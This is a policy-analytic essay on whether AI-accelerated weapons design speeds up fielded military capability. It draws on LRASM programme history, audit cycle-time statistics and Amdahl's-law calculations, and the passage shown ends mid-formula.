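# Whether faster AI-assisted weapons design leads to faster fielded military capability

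## From a design to a weapon in service

Weapons development turns a military need into equipment that troops can use. It starts when a force states something it cannot yet do, and continues through design, prototypes, testing, approval, purchase, manufacture and training. In most countries the armed forces set the need, the government pays, and private or state-owned firms do most of the engineering and building. Officials decide at fixed points whether a project may continue.

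Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far shown the most promise in weapons design, where engineers use it to run simulations faster, propose designs and write software. Faster design does not necessarily give a force its weapon sooner, because somebody must still build the weapon and a unit must learn to use it before it adds to military power. The relevant measure is *fielded capability*, meaning weapons that trained units hold, can operate and can maintain, in numbers large enough to matter.

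### One missile, from need to use

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is a fairly ordinary American cruise missile. An aircraft releases it far from an enemy ship, and it flies to a set point by satellite navigation, then finds the ship with its own sensors. The Pentagon accelerated the programme, but it still went through every stage that a slower one does, and public records show who did what.

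In 2008 the US Pacific Fleet declared an urgent requirement for a weapon that aircraft could use against ships, according to *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office oversees realistic weapons tests. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that approves what new weapons must do, did not sign off on the detailed requirements until March 2015, as the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* records, and by then prototypes had already flown.

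The *design stage* runs from a stated need to a specification that a factory can build. It includes concepts, simulation, detailed engineering and software writing. For LRASM, most of the early work happened in a demonstration project that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2009 to 2013 with Lockheed Martin as the lead contractor. They used the airframe of an existing missile, JASSM, and made the new missile better at telling one target from another.

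According to DARPA's *LRASM* page, the demonstration ended with two prototype flights in 2013, and a third followed in February 2015. Flights like these move a technology up the *technology readiness level* scale, which rates how far engineers have proven it from 1 to 9. Auditors usually consider level 7 mature.

Officials approved the programme in stages. In February 2014 the Pentagon's acquisition office handed authority over it to the Navy. A joint office of DARPA, the Navy and the Air Force managed the work and answered to a board under the Navy's top acquisition official. The board let full development proceed in February 2016, allowed a first batch of missiles in December 2016, and accepted in September 2018 that the weapon had met the threshold for fielding.

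The number of approvals a weapon needs depends partly on its legal category. LRASM is a *major defense acquisition program*, the US category for the most expensive weapon programmes, which get the most oversight and reporting. The Pentagon can also use the *middle tier of acquisition*, which Congress created to bypass the slowest rules, to prototype or field a system within five years. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit agency, covered 75 major programmes and 23 on the middle tier.

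Then the weapon needs a contract and funding. The Navy gave Lockheed Martin the integration and test contract in April 2016 without a competition, citing urgency. Congress approves funds each year, and its decisions can affect the purchase of individual missiles. It cut about $35 million from the 2021 purchase, which shrank the fifth production batch. The next year a stopgap budget prevented the programme from ordering six of the 48 missiles the Navy wanted, according to the Department of Defense's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare Increment 1 (Long Range Anti-Ship Missile)* (2022).

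Testing ran alongside this work. Engineers do *developmental testing* to check whether a system meets its specification, while ordinary users do *operational testing* in realistic conditions. The LRASM programme merged much of the two to save time. DOT&E described the limited tests of fiscal year 2018 as partially successful. It also noted that after later shots from the Navy's F/A-18F fighter, the developers used what they had learned to rework the missile's software. Each such cycle of testing, finding a fault, redesigning and testing again is a *test-and-fix round*.

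Much of LRASM's testing takes place in simulation because a range cannot reproduce everything a missile would meet in a war, but the simulation still depends on real flights. DOT&E reported that testers flew missiles in August and September 2022 partly to collect data for checking the computer model. A shot in July 2024 was supposed to show how much damage the missile does, but DOT&E did not get the data because of trouble with the test instruments.

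Production also depends on the factory and its suppliers. Lockheed Martin finished delivering the first batch in September 2020, nearly four years after the board approved it. By April 2022 the services had 77 of a planned 629 production missiles, enough to fill three B-1B bombers, which can carry 24 each. The planned total kept growing, from 110 missiles at first to 1,215 in the report for 2022.

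In the last stage, aircrews have to learn to plan and fly missions with the missile, and ground crews have to learn to store, check and load it. The programme took part in a large Pacific exercise, Valiant Shield, in September 2020, and the Navy later put test missiles aboard an aircraft carrier to test how well they withstood conditions on board.

The usual end point is *initial operational capability* (IOC), when the first units have a system in its minimum usable form and can operate and maintain it. *Cycle time* is the number of months from the formal start of a programme to IOC. For LRASM the Pentagon used an earlier and looser milestone, "early operational capability". The missile reached it on the Air Force's B-1B in December 2018 and on the Navy's F/A-18E/F in November 2019. The first date came 58 months after the Navy programme began and about ten years after the fleet asked for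 the weapon. The stock in 2022 shows how large the gap can be between reaching such a milestone and having fielded capability as defined above.

In real programmes, the stages do not follow one another in strict order. In December 2021 the services loaded new software onto every LRASM already in their stores. This is a small example of *software-defined capability*, a military function that new code can change on equipment already in service. The missile also has satellite navigation that resists jamming, which is a form of *electronic warfare*. The term covers both the use of radio energy to jam, deceive or detect an opponent and the defence against such use. The navigation code may need changing for as long as the opponent keeps changing its jammers.

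The upgraded version, LRASM 1.1, reached the fleet in November 2023, eight months before its dedicated operational testing started. That testing had been delayed because hardware arrived late from production. The longest chain of dependent steps in a project, which planners call the *critical path*, sets the project's earliest finish date, so finishing a step outside that chain sooner does not move the date.

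### Where AI saves time

AI seems likely to save a lot of time in three kinds of design work, the most familiar of which is simulation. A conventional program that calculates the air flow around a missile solves physics equations at a great many points, and one run can occupy a large computer for hours or days. A neural network trained on thousands of such runs can estimate the answer in seconds, though less accurately. Engineers then run the slow program only on the few shapes worth checking.

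AI can also generate the options. An engineer sets limits on weight, strength and space, and the software produces and scores far more layouts than a team could draw. Broadband Breakfast, a news site, reported that the manufacturer Divergent combines AI-driven design with metal printing to make aircraft and missile components in days. That claim comes from the company itself and covers components, not complete missiles. Its chief executive, Lukas Czinger, complained in the same report that certification standards had not kept up.

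Code may be the clearest case of faster design leading to faster fielding. *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (Lavelle, 2025) describes a request from a crew member on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft for a tool to plan flights while hunting submarines. This planning usually takes up a couple of officers in a squadron every day. Such a tool needs no factory, and the person who asked for it will also use it.

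Some writers expect the gains to extend well beyond such tools. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, described AI-assisted tools and faster contracting as ways to cut acquisition from years to months. It also warned that forces would have to trust the results in combat, and that faster fielding therefore needs faster test results.

### Wonder weapons and slow factories

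The strongest claim for speed concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Jim Mitre, who directs work on emerging risks at the RAND research organisation, made it to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. He said that AGI might give a large advantage to whoever develops it first, through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

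Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so good at finding holes in an enemy's defences that the enemy could not strike back in kind. Such an attack is mostly code, so the step from a finished design to a usable weapon may be short. He gave no example of a missile, submarine or aircraft arriving as suddenly, and extending a claim about code to them would need further argument.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario that does involve hardware, in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. Those submarines are useful as a nuclear deterrent because they are hard to find. Even so, the scenario is about the state of the science.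 A navy that wanted to find submarines this way would still have to build the sensors, place them in the ocean and train people to read them.

The opposite view is that factories, test ranges and institutions set the pace, so faster design mostly lengthens the queue. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, has published a complaint that missiles such as JASSM, from which LRASM was developed, are "handcrafted, over-specified, and reliant on scattered, brittle supply chains". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put more weight on people, urging the Pentagon to recruit more technical talent, reward candid feedback and get its workforce to accept more industrial and operational risk.

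Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who held a senior Pentagon post under President Biden, has stressed the role of institutions for years. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he granted that powerful AI might bring materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, better batteries, or new ways to find submarines. But he disputed the assumption that a technical breakthrough is the same as a government adopting it. He worried that American firms would lead in AI while the American government lagged in using it, and that China might develop the technology later but adopt it faster. Such countries differ in *adoption capacity*, the money and organisational change a force can muster to use a new technology well.

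The two camps disagree less than the phrase "wonder weapon" suggests. Mitre himself, citing Horowitz's 2010 book, told the senators that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. The camps still disagree about whether AI will produce weapons that take little effort to adopt, and whether it will speed up the later stages as well as design.

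### What an assessor of AI models needs to know

AI companies and governments now try to judge how dangerous a new model could be before its release, including whether it could help design weapons. An assessor can measure *design uplift*, which is how many times faster the design stage becomes with AI, by giving two groups of engineers the same task and only one group the model. A defence ministry cares about *end-to-end uplift*, which is how many times faster the whole path from need to fielded capability becomes with AI. A tenfold design uplift might produce an end-to-end uplift barely above one for a warship and close to ten for software.

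Pruet and colleagues list AI's effect on militarily useful science among the main uncertainties that AI developers should help resolve, because it determines how soon and how far the military balance could shift. Several of the senior security officials they interviewed thought adoption would be the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

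If AI does speed up military science and planners have assumed the old pace, they will buy submarines and missiles suited to conditions that no longer exist. Believing too readily in a sudden decisive weapon is also dangerous, because it can give a country that trails in AI a reason to strike first. In Pruet and colleagues' comparison, such a country loses more by attacking than by waiting if the leader's gains come gradually, but has a reason to attack first if the gains would be abrupt and decisive. Mitre similarly warned that what states believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology. Inflated estimates of end-to-end uplift add to the fear that a rival will suddenly gain a decisive weapon.

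The first step in answering the question is to establish how long weapons take to reach service. GAO now puts the average at more than 12 years for the costliest American programmes. From those times one can calculate the most that faster design could save, and then look at what happened to weapons that engineers did design quickly. The next step is to examine what limits speed in the later stages, including testing and certification, factories and shipyards, procurement rules, and the readiness of units. Drone makers and jamming crews in Ukraine, and weapons that change through software, are cases where design and fielding nearly coincide. The remaining steps are to consider the argument that AI will shorten the later stages too, the attempts to measure its effect on time to service, and the consequences for military power.

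## Measuring how long a weapon takes to reach service

The measured time a weapon takes to reach service depends on which events are chosen as the start and end. The LRASM missile took 58 months to reach early operational capability counting from the start of the Navy programme, or about ten years counting from the Pacific Fleet's request. Counting to April 2022, when the services had 77 production missiles, the figures are 98 months and roughly 14 years. All four figures come from the same public dates, and the longest is almost three times the shortest.

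### Choosing the start and the finish

Most studies measure from a formal decision because officials sign and date it. For most programmes, GAO uses the start of full engineering development, usually approved at milestone B. A few programmes start earlier, at milestone A, which opens a phase for maturing the technology. Shipbuilding follows a different sequence, so GAO uses the award of the detailed design contract as a rough equivalent.

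Cycle time is counted from a program's formal start, so it excludes earlier design work. Engineers often explore concepts and fly demonstrators before that point, as DARPA and Lockheed Martin did for LRASM. Cycle time does include prototype building, testing and the first production, which better design tools may do little to speed up. It is therefore a poor measure of the design stage, though people often cite it when arguing for faster design.

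Administrative start dates can also make a programme look newer than it is. The XM30, an Army infantry fighting vehicle, entered the middle tier in 2018, but the Pentagon counts its five-year limit from the first commitment of funds in 2021, which leaves out three years.

The end date is harder to choose. First flight is easy to date but understates the time a weapon takes to reach service. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in October 2001 and first flew it in December 2006. The Marine Corps declared initial operational capability (IOC) in July 2015, almost 14 years after the contract. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production, the planned peak rate, until March 2024. By then the company had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft, so using that date would overstate how long the F-35 took to reach service.

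IOC can also come too early. The F-111 strike aircraft reached it in 1967, after about six years, but needed several more years of fixes before it was fully operational, according to Acquisition Talk's *Did the 5000-series lead to longer cycle time for aircraft development?* (2021). The Air Force declared IOC for its KC-46A tanker in October 2024, although GAO noted that the programme had not yet reached its separate milestone for having the required assets available.

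The end point closest to fielded capability is the date when units hold a useful number of the weapon, but someone has to decide what number is useful. Full operational capability, the next standard milestone after initial operational capability (IOC), is usually declared only when all the planned units have the weapon, which may be much later. IOC is probably the least bad choice for comparing many programmes, because most report it. For a single weapon, it also helps to know how many the force had a few years later.

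### The audit figures of July 2026

Of the 75 major programmes in GAO's 2026 assessment, 43 had reached IOC after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it and expected to take 149 months on average. The remaining 15 either reported no date or had a classified one.

GAO's headline figure of just over 12 years matches the 149 months that unfinished programmes are expected to take, so it doesn't measure how long finished ones took. The average for all 60 programmes with dates is about 137 months, or 11.4 years.

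The headline average of 149 months is probably too low even as a forecast, because it leaves out six programmes that have not set a new IOC date. Most of them are redoing their plans after long delays. If each of the six took 15 years, adding them to the 17 programmes already counted would raise the expected average to about 157 months.

Some of the dates GAO did count also look doubtful. Only two programmes officially delayed IOC by more than a year, but eight others delayed earlier steps, such as operational testing or the decision on full-rate production. The Columbia-class submarine is officially six months late for IOC, but the programme estimates that the lead boat is at least 18 months behind its contract date. GAO expects the average to keep rising.

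In June 2025 GAO reported that the average had risen by 18 months in a single year, to almost 12 years. American engineering is unlikely to have slowed by that much in so short a time. Programmes join and leave the list each year, which GAO says accounts for some of the change, and long delays in a few programmes can also raise the average.

The list also generally includes only programmes that will cost more than $1 billion to develop or more than $4.5 billion to buy, in 2024 dollars. GAO excludes classified programmes and the Missile Defense Agency's main system. The average is therefore a poor guide to small drones, software tools and secret aircraft, some of which may reach units much sooner.

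### Have weapons become slower to field?

The longer statistical record does not show a general slowdown. David Tate's *Acquisition Cycle Time* (2016), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, measured the time from programme initiation to IOC or its nearest equivalent, such as the date when the first unit received its equipment. Across about 100 programmes and parts of programmes, the median had stayed at roughly eight years since the late 1980s, with no upward trend for aircraft, ships, ground systems or space systems. The programmes with the largest procurement budgets had become slower, and Tate suspected that these highly visible cases had created the impression that all programmes had.

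Morgan Dwyer, Brenen Tidwell and Alec Blivas reached a similar result in *Cycle Times and Cycles of Acquisition Reform* (2020), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They studied more than 200 programmes and parts of programmes begun since 1963. The mean cycle time was 6.9 years and the median 6.6, and cycle times for completed programmes did not change significantly over time.

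The CSIS researchers also sorted the programmes into eight eras of reform, according to whether the Secretary of Defense's office kept tight control or left more decisions to the services. Programmes begun in the decentralised eras took an average of 15.6 months longer to reach IOC, which counts against reformers' claim that central oversight causes delay. This is only an association, since the eras also differed in the weapons the Pentagon chose to build, and the researchers thought technical factors such as complexity probably set the schedule.

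The CSIS mean is about four years shorter than GAO's, partly because the two count programmes differently. Dwyer (2020) explained in *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs*, a longer report on the same data, that she entered upgrades and variants separately where she could, and follow-on versions tend to be quicker. Some of them started at milestone C, the approval to begin production, after most of their development was done. GAO instead averages the programmes in its portfolio in a given year. A programme that lasts 20 years appears in many more annual portfolios than one that lasts five, which probably raises GAO's average.

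*Competing in Time* (2021), by Bill Greenwalt and Dan Patt for the Hudson Institute, gives a much gloomier history. They measured the time from the origin of a new concept to first fielding. By that measure, ships and aircraft commonly took around five years before the early 1960s, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced the planning and budgeting system that the Pentagon still uses. New designs now take more than ten years.

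Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, gave similar figures for aircraft in an interview that the blog Acquisition Talk quoted. She put the mean at five years between 1945 and 1974, followed by 11 years for the F-18, 16 for the B-2 and 20 for the F-22. She blamed the increase on the Pentagon's 1975 acquisition rulebook. The blog's author replied that most of those rules predated 1975, and that the A-10, the F-16 and other quickly developed aircraft of that period had come through irregular routes.

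These findings are more consistent than they seem. The typical major programme, which may be an upgrade, has taken about the same time for decades, while brand-new combat aircraft now take far longer than they used to. Seven or eight years is a reasonable starting estimate for an upgraded missile, but ten to twenty is more realistic for an entirely new aircraft.

Weapons became enormously more complex over those decades, and Tate suggested that the median stayed flat because design and manufacturing methods improved at roughly the same pace. He admitted that this is partly circular, because the Pentagon cancelled overly ambitious programmes, which then dropped out of the statistics. But if he is right, earlier improvements in engineering tools led to more ambitious weapons rather than faster delivery. AI could have the same effect unless the people who set requirements choose to use it to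 field weapons sooner.

Cycle-time statistics also leave out the years spent on cancelled programmes, because they count only the attempt that succeeds. Tate cited an Army review which found that only about a quarter of the service's development spending between 1995 and 2009 went to programmes that fielded something. The Marine Corps began trying to buy a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier in 1995, and as of 2016, when Tate was writing, the Corps did not expect to field one before 2025. GAO's latest report lists three more programmes as cancelled or close to it: the M-10 Booker armoured vehicle, the Constellation-class frigate and a control system for GPS satellites. They had spent more than seven, five and 13 years in development, respectively.

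### How much of the total is design?

None of these averages separates design from the other stages. Dwyer's cycle times, for example, combine the design work after programme start with early production and both kinds of testing. GAO's 132-month average does not show what share of the time went on design.

Milestone dates partly separate design time from production time. The Decker-Wagner report, the 2011 Army review that Tate cited, advised planners to expect six to 11 years between the decision to seek new equipment and milestone C, even for a new system using only proven technologies, and eight to 14 years for a revolutionary weapon. These ranges cover the period before production, but they include prototypes, tests and approvals as well as design.

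LRASM's dates have the same problem. The programme took 24 months to get approval for full development, ten more to get approval for the first batch of missiles, and another 24 to reach early operational capability. These periods don't correspond to design, testing and production, because DARPA's contractors had done much of the design before the first period began, and engineers were still changing the software around the end of the last one. Any estimate of the share of time spent on design has to come from the detailed schedule of a particular programme or be an assumption.

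### Three crash programmes

Some weapons reached combat far faster than any of these averages. In the spring of 1940, Britain ordered 320 P-51 Mustang fighters from North American Aviation without waiting for a prototype. The company used an engine that was already in production, and the first aircraft flew that October, about five months after the order. The P-51's reputation for fast development comes mostly from this first design. Royal Air Force squadrons first flew the Mustang on operations in May 1942, two years after the order. The version with the Merlin engine, which escorted American bombers deep into Germany, did not enter combat until December 1943.

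The Navy's Polaris missile is probably a better model for a large programme. The Navy started it at the end of 1956, and the submarine *George Washington* left on the first Polaris patrol in November 1960, a little under four years later. Teams developed the missile, warhead, launching system and submarine at the same time. The yard inserted a missile section into an attack submarine already under construction, which saved years of shipbuilding. The Navy also accepted a first missile with less range than it wanted and planned better versions to follow. The haste also led to an unreliable safety device in early Polaris warheads, which engineers needed years to correct.

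The GBU-28 is the extreme case, going from idea to use in about a month. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force found that its bombs could not reach Iraq's deepest command bunkers. Engineers filled surplus Army gun barrels with explosive, added a laser guidance kit from an existing bomb, and ran only a few tests, including a rocket-sled run into concrete. Aircraft dropped two of the bombs near Baghdad just before the ceasefire. That was enough for an urgent target, but a force with so few of them hardly has a fielded capability in the sense used here.

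In all three cases much of the weapon already existed, such as an engine, a submarine hull or a gun barrel. The sponsors also ran steps in parallel or skipped them, and accepted that the first version would have faults. Design was quick too, but faster design alone would not have brought the weapons into service this quickly.

Tate's list of what the Pentagon can get quickly fits this pattern. It includes commercial products such as the mine-resistant trucks sent to Iraq and Afghanistan, new combinations of existing systems, and weapons whose main technologies had already been proven in earlier demonstrations, such as the Predator drone. It also includes the F-117A stealth aircraft, whose sponsors accepted ordinary performance in most respects to get one urgent improvement. Tate warned that the quick route often leads to a fragile first version, as it did with Predator. He also argued that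 immature technology, or very large amounts of new software, would slow a programme even with ideal management and no red tape.

### The comparison with China

In 2022 Major General Cameron Holt, then a senior contracting official in the US Air Force, said that China was acquiring advanced weapons five to six times faster than the United States. If he meant cycle time, China would take a fifth to a sixth as long, which is 14 to 17 months using the CSIS mean or 22 to 26 months using GAO's 132 months.

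The Chinese programmes that CSIS examined took much longer than that. From press reports, CSIS estimated about 15 years for the J-20 stealth fighter and about ten each for the Y-20 transport aircraft, the Type 093 submarine and the Type 052A destroyer. The quickest of the five, the aircraft carrier *Shandong*, took about five years. The American average for ships and submarines is 7.5 years, so the *Shandong* was about 1.5 times as fast.

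The CSIS comparison also has weaknesses, which CSIS acknowledged. It covers only a handful of systems and takes their start dates from media reports of when development or contracts began. It also compares the J-20 with a 6.6-year average for American aircraft that includes upgrades. The F-22 is a fairer match, and by Coleman's figure of 20 years for the F-22, China was about a third faster. Even this is rough, since she and CSIS may have counted from different starting points.

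Holt may have meant how quickly China buys and builds weapons once it has a design. If so, cycle times cannot settle the question because, as Dwyer noted, they do not measure the pace of full production. China could take longer to produce the first unit of a weapon and still reach the hundredth much sooner.

China may also have an advantage in smaller systems. Greenwalt and Patt counted 25 new Chinese drones fielded between 2010 and 2020, including stealthy ones for aircraft carriers. They took this as evidence that China may allocate money more quickly, but said the subject needed more study. The count can't be compared directly with the American averages, because many smaller drones would fall below the cost threshold for those averages. A fair test would compare the same class of weapon in both countries, measuring from the same kind of decision until each force has a useful number in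 its units. Until someone does that, the "five to six times faster" figure is a poor basis for planning.

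## Calculating how much time faster design can save

If no one has measured what share of the time needed to field a weapon goes to design, an analyst can assume a share, calculate how much time faster design would save, and see how much the answer changes with the assumption. Many people who doubt that AI will bring weapons into service much sooner are implicitly making this kind of calculation.

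### The bottleneck argument

Sean Lavelle, the Navy engineering officer who described the P-8 planning tool, stated the argument most clearly in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He asked what would limit weapons development if AGI arrived. In his account, development runs from battlefield observations through ideas, basic science, engineering, testing and manufacturing to deployment, and skilled human thought is the scarcest input at every step today. If AI made it plentiful, the scarce inputs would be laboratories, production lines, test ranges and data from the field. An AI could draft plans and run simulations very quickly, but somebody would still have to assemble the parts and measure how the materials behave.

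In its strict form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Design takes up a limited share of the path from need to fielded capability.
2. AI speeds up design and leaves the other stages as slow as before.
3. The stages run one after another, so their times add up.
4. Faster design therefore cannot save more time than design took in the first place.

Lavelle's argument was less strict. He expected AGI to speed up the whole cycle, and wrote that the pace of military innovation could shift from decades to weeks. In the strict argument, the speed of the later stages is fixed, but Lavelle saw their slowness as a reason to invest in them. He wanted the United States to build flexible factories, more test capacity and better satellite links now, so that new designs would not be delayed.

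### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a formula for the same problem. In 1967 Gene Amdahl considered computers with many processors, which can share only some of the work between them. However many processors an engineer adds, the remaining work takes as long as before. The formula is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the fraction of the original time spent on design, the part that speeds up, and 1 − *p* is the fraction that does not change. The design uplift, *s*, is how many times faster design becomes. The end-to-end uplift, *S*, is how many times faster the whole path becomes.

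Suppose design takes 25 percent of GAO's 132-month average and AI makes design ten times faster. The 25 percent share and the tenfold speedup are both assumptions. Design would fall from 33 months to 3.3, while the other stages would still take 99 months. The total would be about 102 months, which is 1.29 times faster. Even if design took no time, the total would be 99 months, or 1.33 times faster.

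Most of the saving comes from the first improvements. Doubling the speed of design saves 16.5 months and making it ten times faster saves 29.7, but going from ten to a hundred times faster saves about three more. If a company measured a design uplift of 10 in its old model and 100 in its new one, it would learn very little from the difference about when a weapon of this kind would reach a unit.

The assumed share of design matters much more. The table keeps the 132 months and changes only that share.

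| Assumed design share | Total if design is ten times faster | Total if design takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 120 months (1.10 times faster) | 119 months (1.11 times faster) |
| 25 percent | 102 months (1.29 times faster) | 99 months (1.33 times faster) |
| 50 percent | 73 months (1.82 times faster) | 66 months (2 times faster) |
| 75 percent | 43 months (3.08 times faster) | 33 months (4 times faster) |

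To halve the 132 months with design ten times faster, design would have to fill about 56 percent of the path.

The result depends just as much on the assumption that the other stages stay slow. If they became 1.5 times faster (also an assumption), they would take 66 months instead of 99. That saves 33 months, as much as eliminating design altogether. So if AI speeds up testing and manufacturing even modestly, the end-to-end speedup would be much larger than the table shows.

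### How much of the time is design

For at least one missile, design took close to the assumed 25 percent of the schedule. Jardine, Moseley and colleagues (2019), in *Schedule Estimating Relationship (SER) Development Using Missile and Radar Datasets*, collected dates for 58 missile and smart munition programmes for the Navy's cost analysts. One is ATACMS, a ground-launched Army ballistic missile. Full development started in February 1986. The critical design review, where officials check that the detailed design is ready to build, followed in March 1987, and the missile reached IOC in August 1990. Design up to that review took 13 of the 54 months, or 24 percent.

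Counting from an earlier starting point more than doubles design's share of the timeline. ATACMS passed milestone A in October 1982, 40 months before full development began. If engineers had spent all 40 months on design, which is surely an overestimate, design would have taken 53 of 94 months, or 56 percent. Designing ten times faster would then have cut the 94 months to about 46, an end-to-end uplift of 2.0, compared with only about 1.3 when counting from the start of full development.

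Even a schedule measured from milestone A can leave out earlier development work. Jardine and colleagues noted that the APG-66, a fighter radar, had a short recorded schedule because its developers had built a prototype before the government stated a requirement. They also found no statistically significant relationship between missiles' schedules and technical characteristics such as weight, range and speed, because the schedules varied so much. Given that variation, 24 percent may not be typical of missiles.

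Milestone data can set an upper limit on how much time faster design saves. MITRE (2016), a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, found that major programmes took a median of 62 months from the start of full development to the approval of first production, and 38 months from there to initial operational capability (IOC). Together these give about 100 months, though the total is rough because the medians come from different sets of programmes. Even if design filled all 62 months and AI reduced them to nothing, programmes would reach IOC only about 2.6 times faster. Since those months also include building and testing prototypes, the real limit is lower.

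A share of a programme's cost is not a share of its time, so budgets cannot replace dates in this calculation, even though programmes report them every year. *Benchmarking Schedules for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, a RAND study by Light, Leonard and colleagues (2018), measures the overlap between development and production as the share of the development budget that a programme plans to spend after the first production contract. That is reasonable for predicting schedules, but it does not measure the share of time. Three hundred engineers working for one year cost about as much as 30 engineers working for ten, but take a tenth of the time. Suppose that design accounts for 10 percent of a programme's cost and 40 percent of its time. If design became ten times faster, an analyst who put the cost share into Amdahl's law would calculate an end-to-end uplift of 1.10, when the correct figure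 is 1.56.

For software, *p* can be close to one. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that almost every stage of software development, including testing, happens on a computer, so AI can repeat the whole loop thousands of times without any physical steps. Drugs and computer chips need physical steps. But even software needs a very high design share to get the full benefit. If writing and testing code takes 90 percent of the path and becomes ten times faster, the end-to-end uplift is 5.3, and it passes nine only when that share reaches about 99 percent.

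The share also depends on who does the work. According to Lavelle, the squadron's planning tool would have taken several years through the normal acquisition system. If contracts and approvals would have taken up most of those years, faster coding would have saved little time. When an officer with the right skills writes the tool for a colleague, most of these steps disappear and coding takes up most of the time.

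### Design work inside the test programme

Engineers continue designing during the test programme, because each test-and-fix round includes a redesign. The calculation so far treats design as a block of work at the beginning. Amdahl's law still works if *p* includes the later design, but an analyst who counts only the design done before the design review will underestimate *p*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a missile needs six test-and-fix rounds of six months each, and that half of each round is redesign. If AI makes redesign ten times faster, the three months of redesign in each round shrink to 0.3, but building and flying the next test missile still takes three months. The six rounds then take about 20 months instead of 36. If the designs are also good enough that three rounds suffice, the total falls to about ten months.

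Assume again that the 132 months include 33 of initial design, and that 36 of the other 99 are test-and-fix rounds of this kind. If both initial design and redesign become ten times faster, the total falls to about 86 months. If the number of rounds also halves, it falls to about 76 months, 1.7 times faster than before. The simple calculation gave 102 months because it did not speed up the 18 months of redesign and assumed that better design cannot reduce the amount of testing.

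Both corrections depend on how long a real programme spends in this loop. Formal testing of ATACMS, from the first developmental test to the last operational one, ran from March 1989 to June 1990. That is 15 months, so the assumed 36 months would be far too long for that missile.

There is some evidence that good design work prevents later delays. In a 2020 report, GAO compared programmes that did and did not follow its recommended practices, which include releasing at least 90 percent of design drawings and testing an integrated prototype by the critical design review. Schedules grew about 10 to 13 percent beyond plan in programmes that followed the practices, and 43 to 50 percent in the others. Some of the gap probably arises because drawings are easier to finish on time in easier programmes. AI could help teams finish drawings earlier, but the drawings are useful only if the design is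 right, and teams would still have to build a prototype to test.

Faster redesign could also lead to more testing. In the missile example, if engineers used the time saved to run 11 rounds instead of six, the work would again take 36 months, though the missile might be better.

Each design change can also invalidate earlier test results. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) analyses this problem for computer chips, where changing one line of the code that describes a circuit can alter its physical layout and timing. In a hypothetical project of 100 time units, with 20 for design, 10 for coordination and 70 for checking, making design 20 times faster cuts the total to 81. If engineers also have to redo only a quarter of the checks after a change, but spend four more units on record-keeping, the total falls to 32.5. For a missile, the time saved would depend partly on how many earlier flight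 tests remain valid after engineers change a fin or a few lines of guidance code.

Wang also considered what happens when designs become so easy to produce that they overwhelm the people and machines that check them. The queue will keep growing unless designs arrive, on average, more slowly than testers can check them. A test range that can handle six designs a year keeps up if engineers send five. But if AI lets them send ten, the queue grows by four designs a year, and a good design may wait behind several poor ones. Engineers can first screen designs in simulation, as Wang recommends for chips, provided the screening does not replace the final test.

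### Critical paths and overlapping stages

In a real programme, many teams work at once, and only the steps on the critical path determine the finish date. Assuming that stages run one after another simplifies the arithmetic but ignores this overlap.

Suppose a missile's airframe takes 24 months to design and six months to build as a prototype, while a supplier, starting at the same time, takes 20 months to develop the rocket motor. Flight tests need both and last 12 months. The airframe is ready at month 30, so the project takes 42 months. If AI cuts airframe design to 2.4 months, the airframe is ready at month 8.4, but tests cannot start until the motor arrives at month 20, so the project takes 32 months. Cutting 21.6 months from design therefore shortens the project by only ten. Designing the airframe even faster would save no more time, so the programme should work on the motor instead.

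Programmes also overlap steps that do depend on one another, a practice planners call concurrency. Officials approved the first production of ATACMS in January 1989, two months before developmental testing started. Light and colleagues mentioned an extreme case, in which the Pentagon awarded the first F-35 production contract in July 2007, years before formal approval to begin production.

Faster design saves less time when production starts before the design is finished. Suppose design takes 24 months, building takes 36, and building starts a year before the design is finished. The project takes 48 months. If design were ten times faster, building could start after 2.4 months and finish after 38.4. That saves 9.6 months, less than half of the 21.6 months cut from design.

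But faster design could also remove the need to overlap design and construction, an advantage that Amdahl's law does not count. Building from unfinished drawings is risky, since a late change can force workers to tear out what they have already built. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, cites a 2006 memorandum in which the Navy's acquisition chief blamed a high degree of overlap for much of the cost growth of the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship. In the example above, the faster schedule has no overlap and is still almost ten months shorter than the schedule with overlap.

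### Weak links

Economists have studied a similar problem for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model in which every task is essential, so that even unlimited output of some tasks leaves the total limited by the others. They call these limiting tasks weak links. The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *c* of all costs, total output rises by a factor of:

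(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

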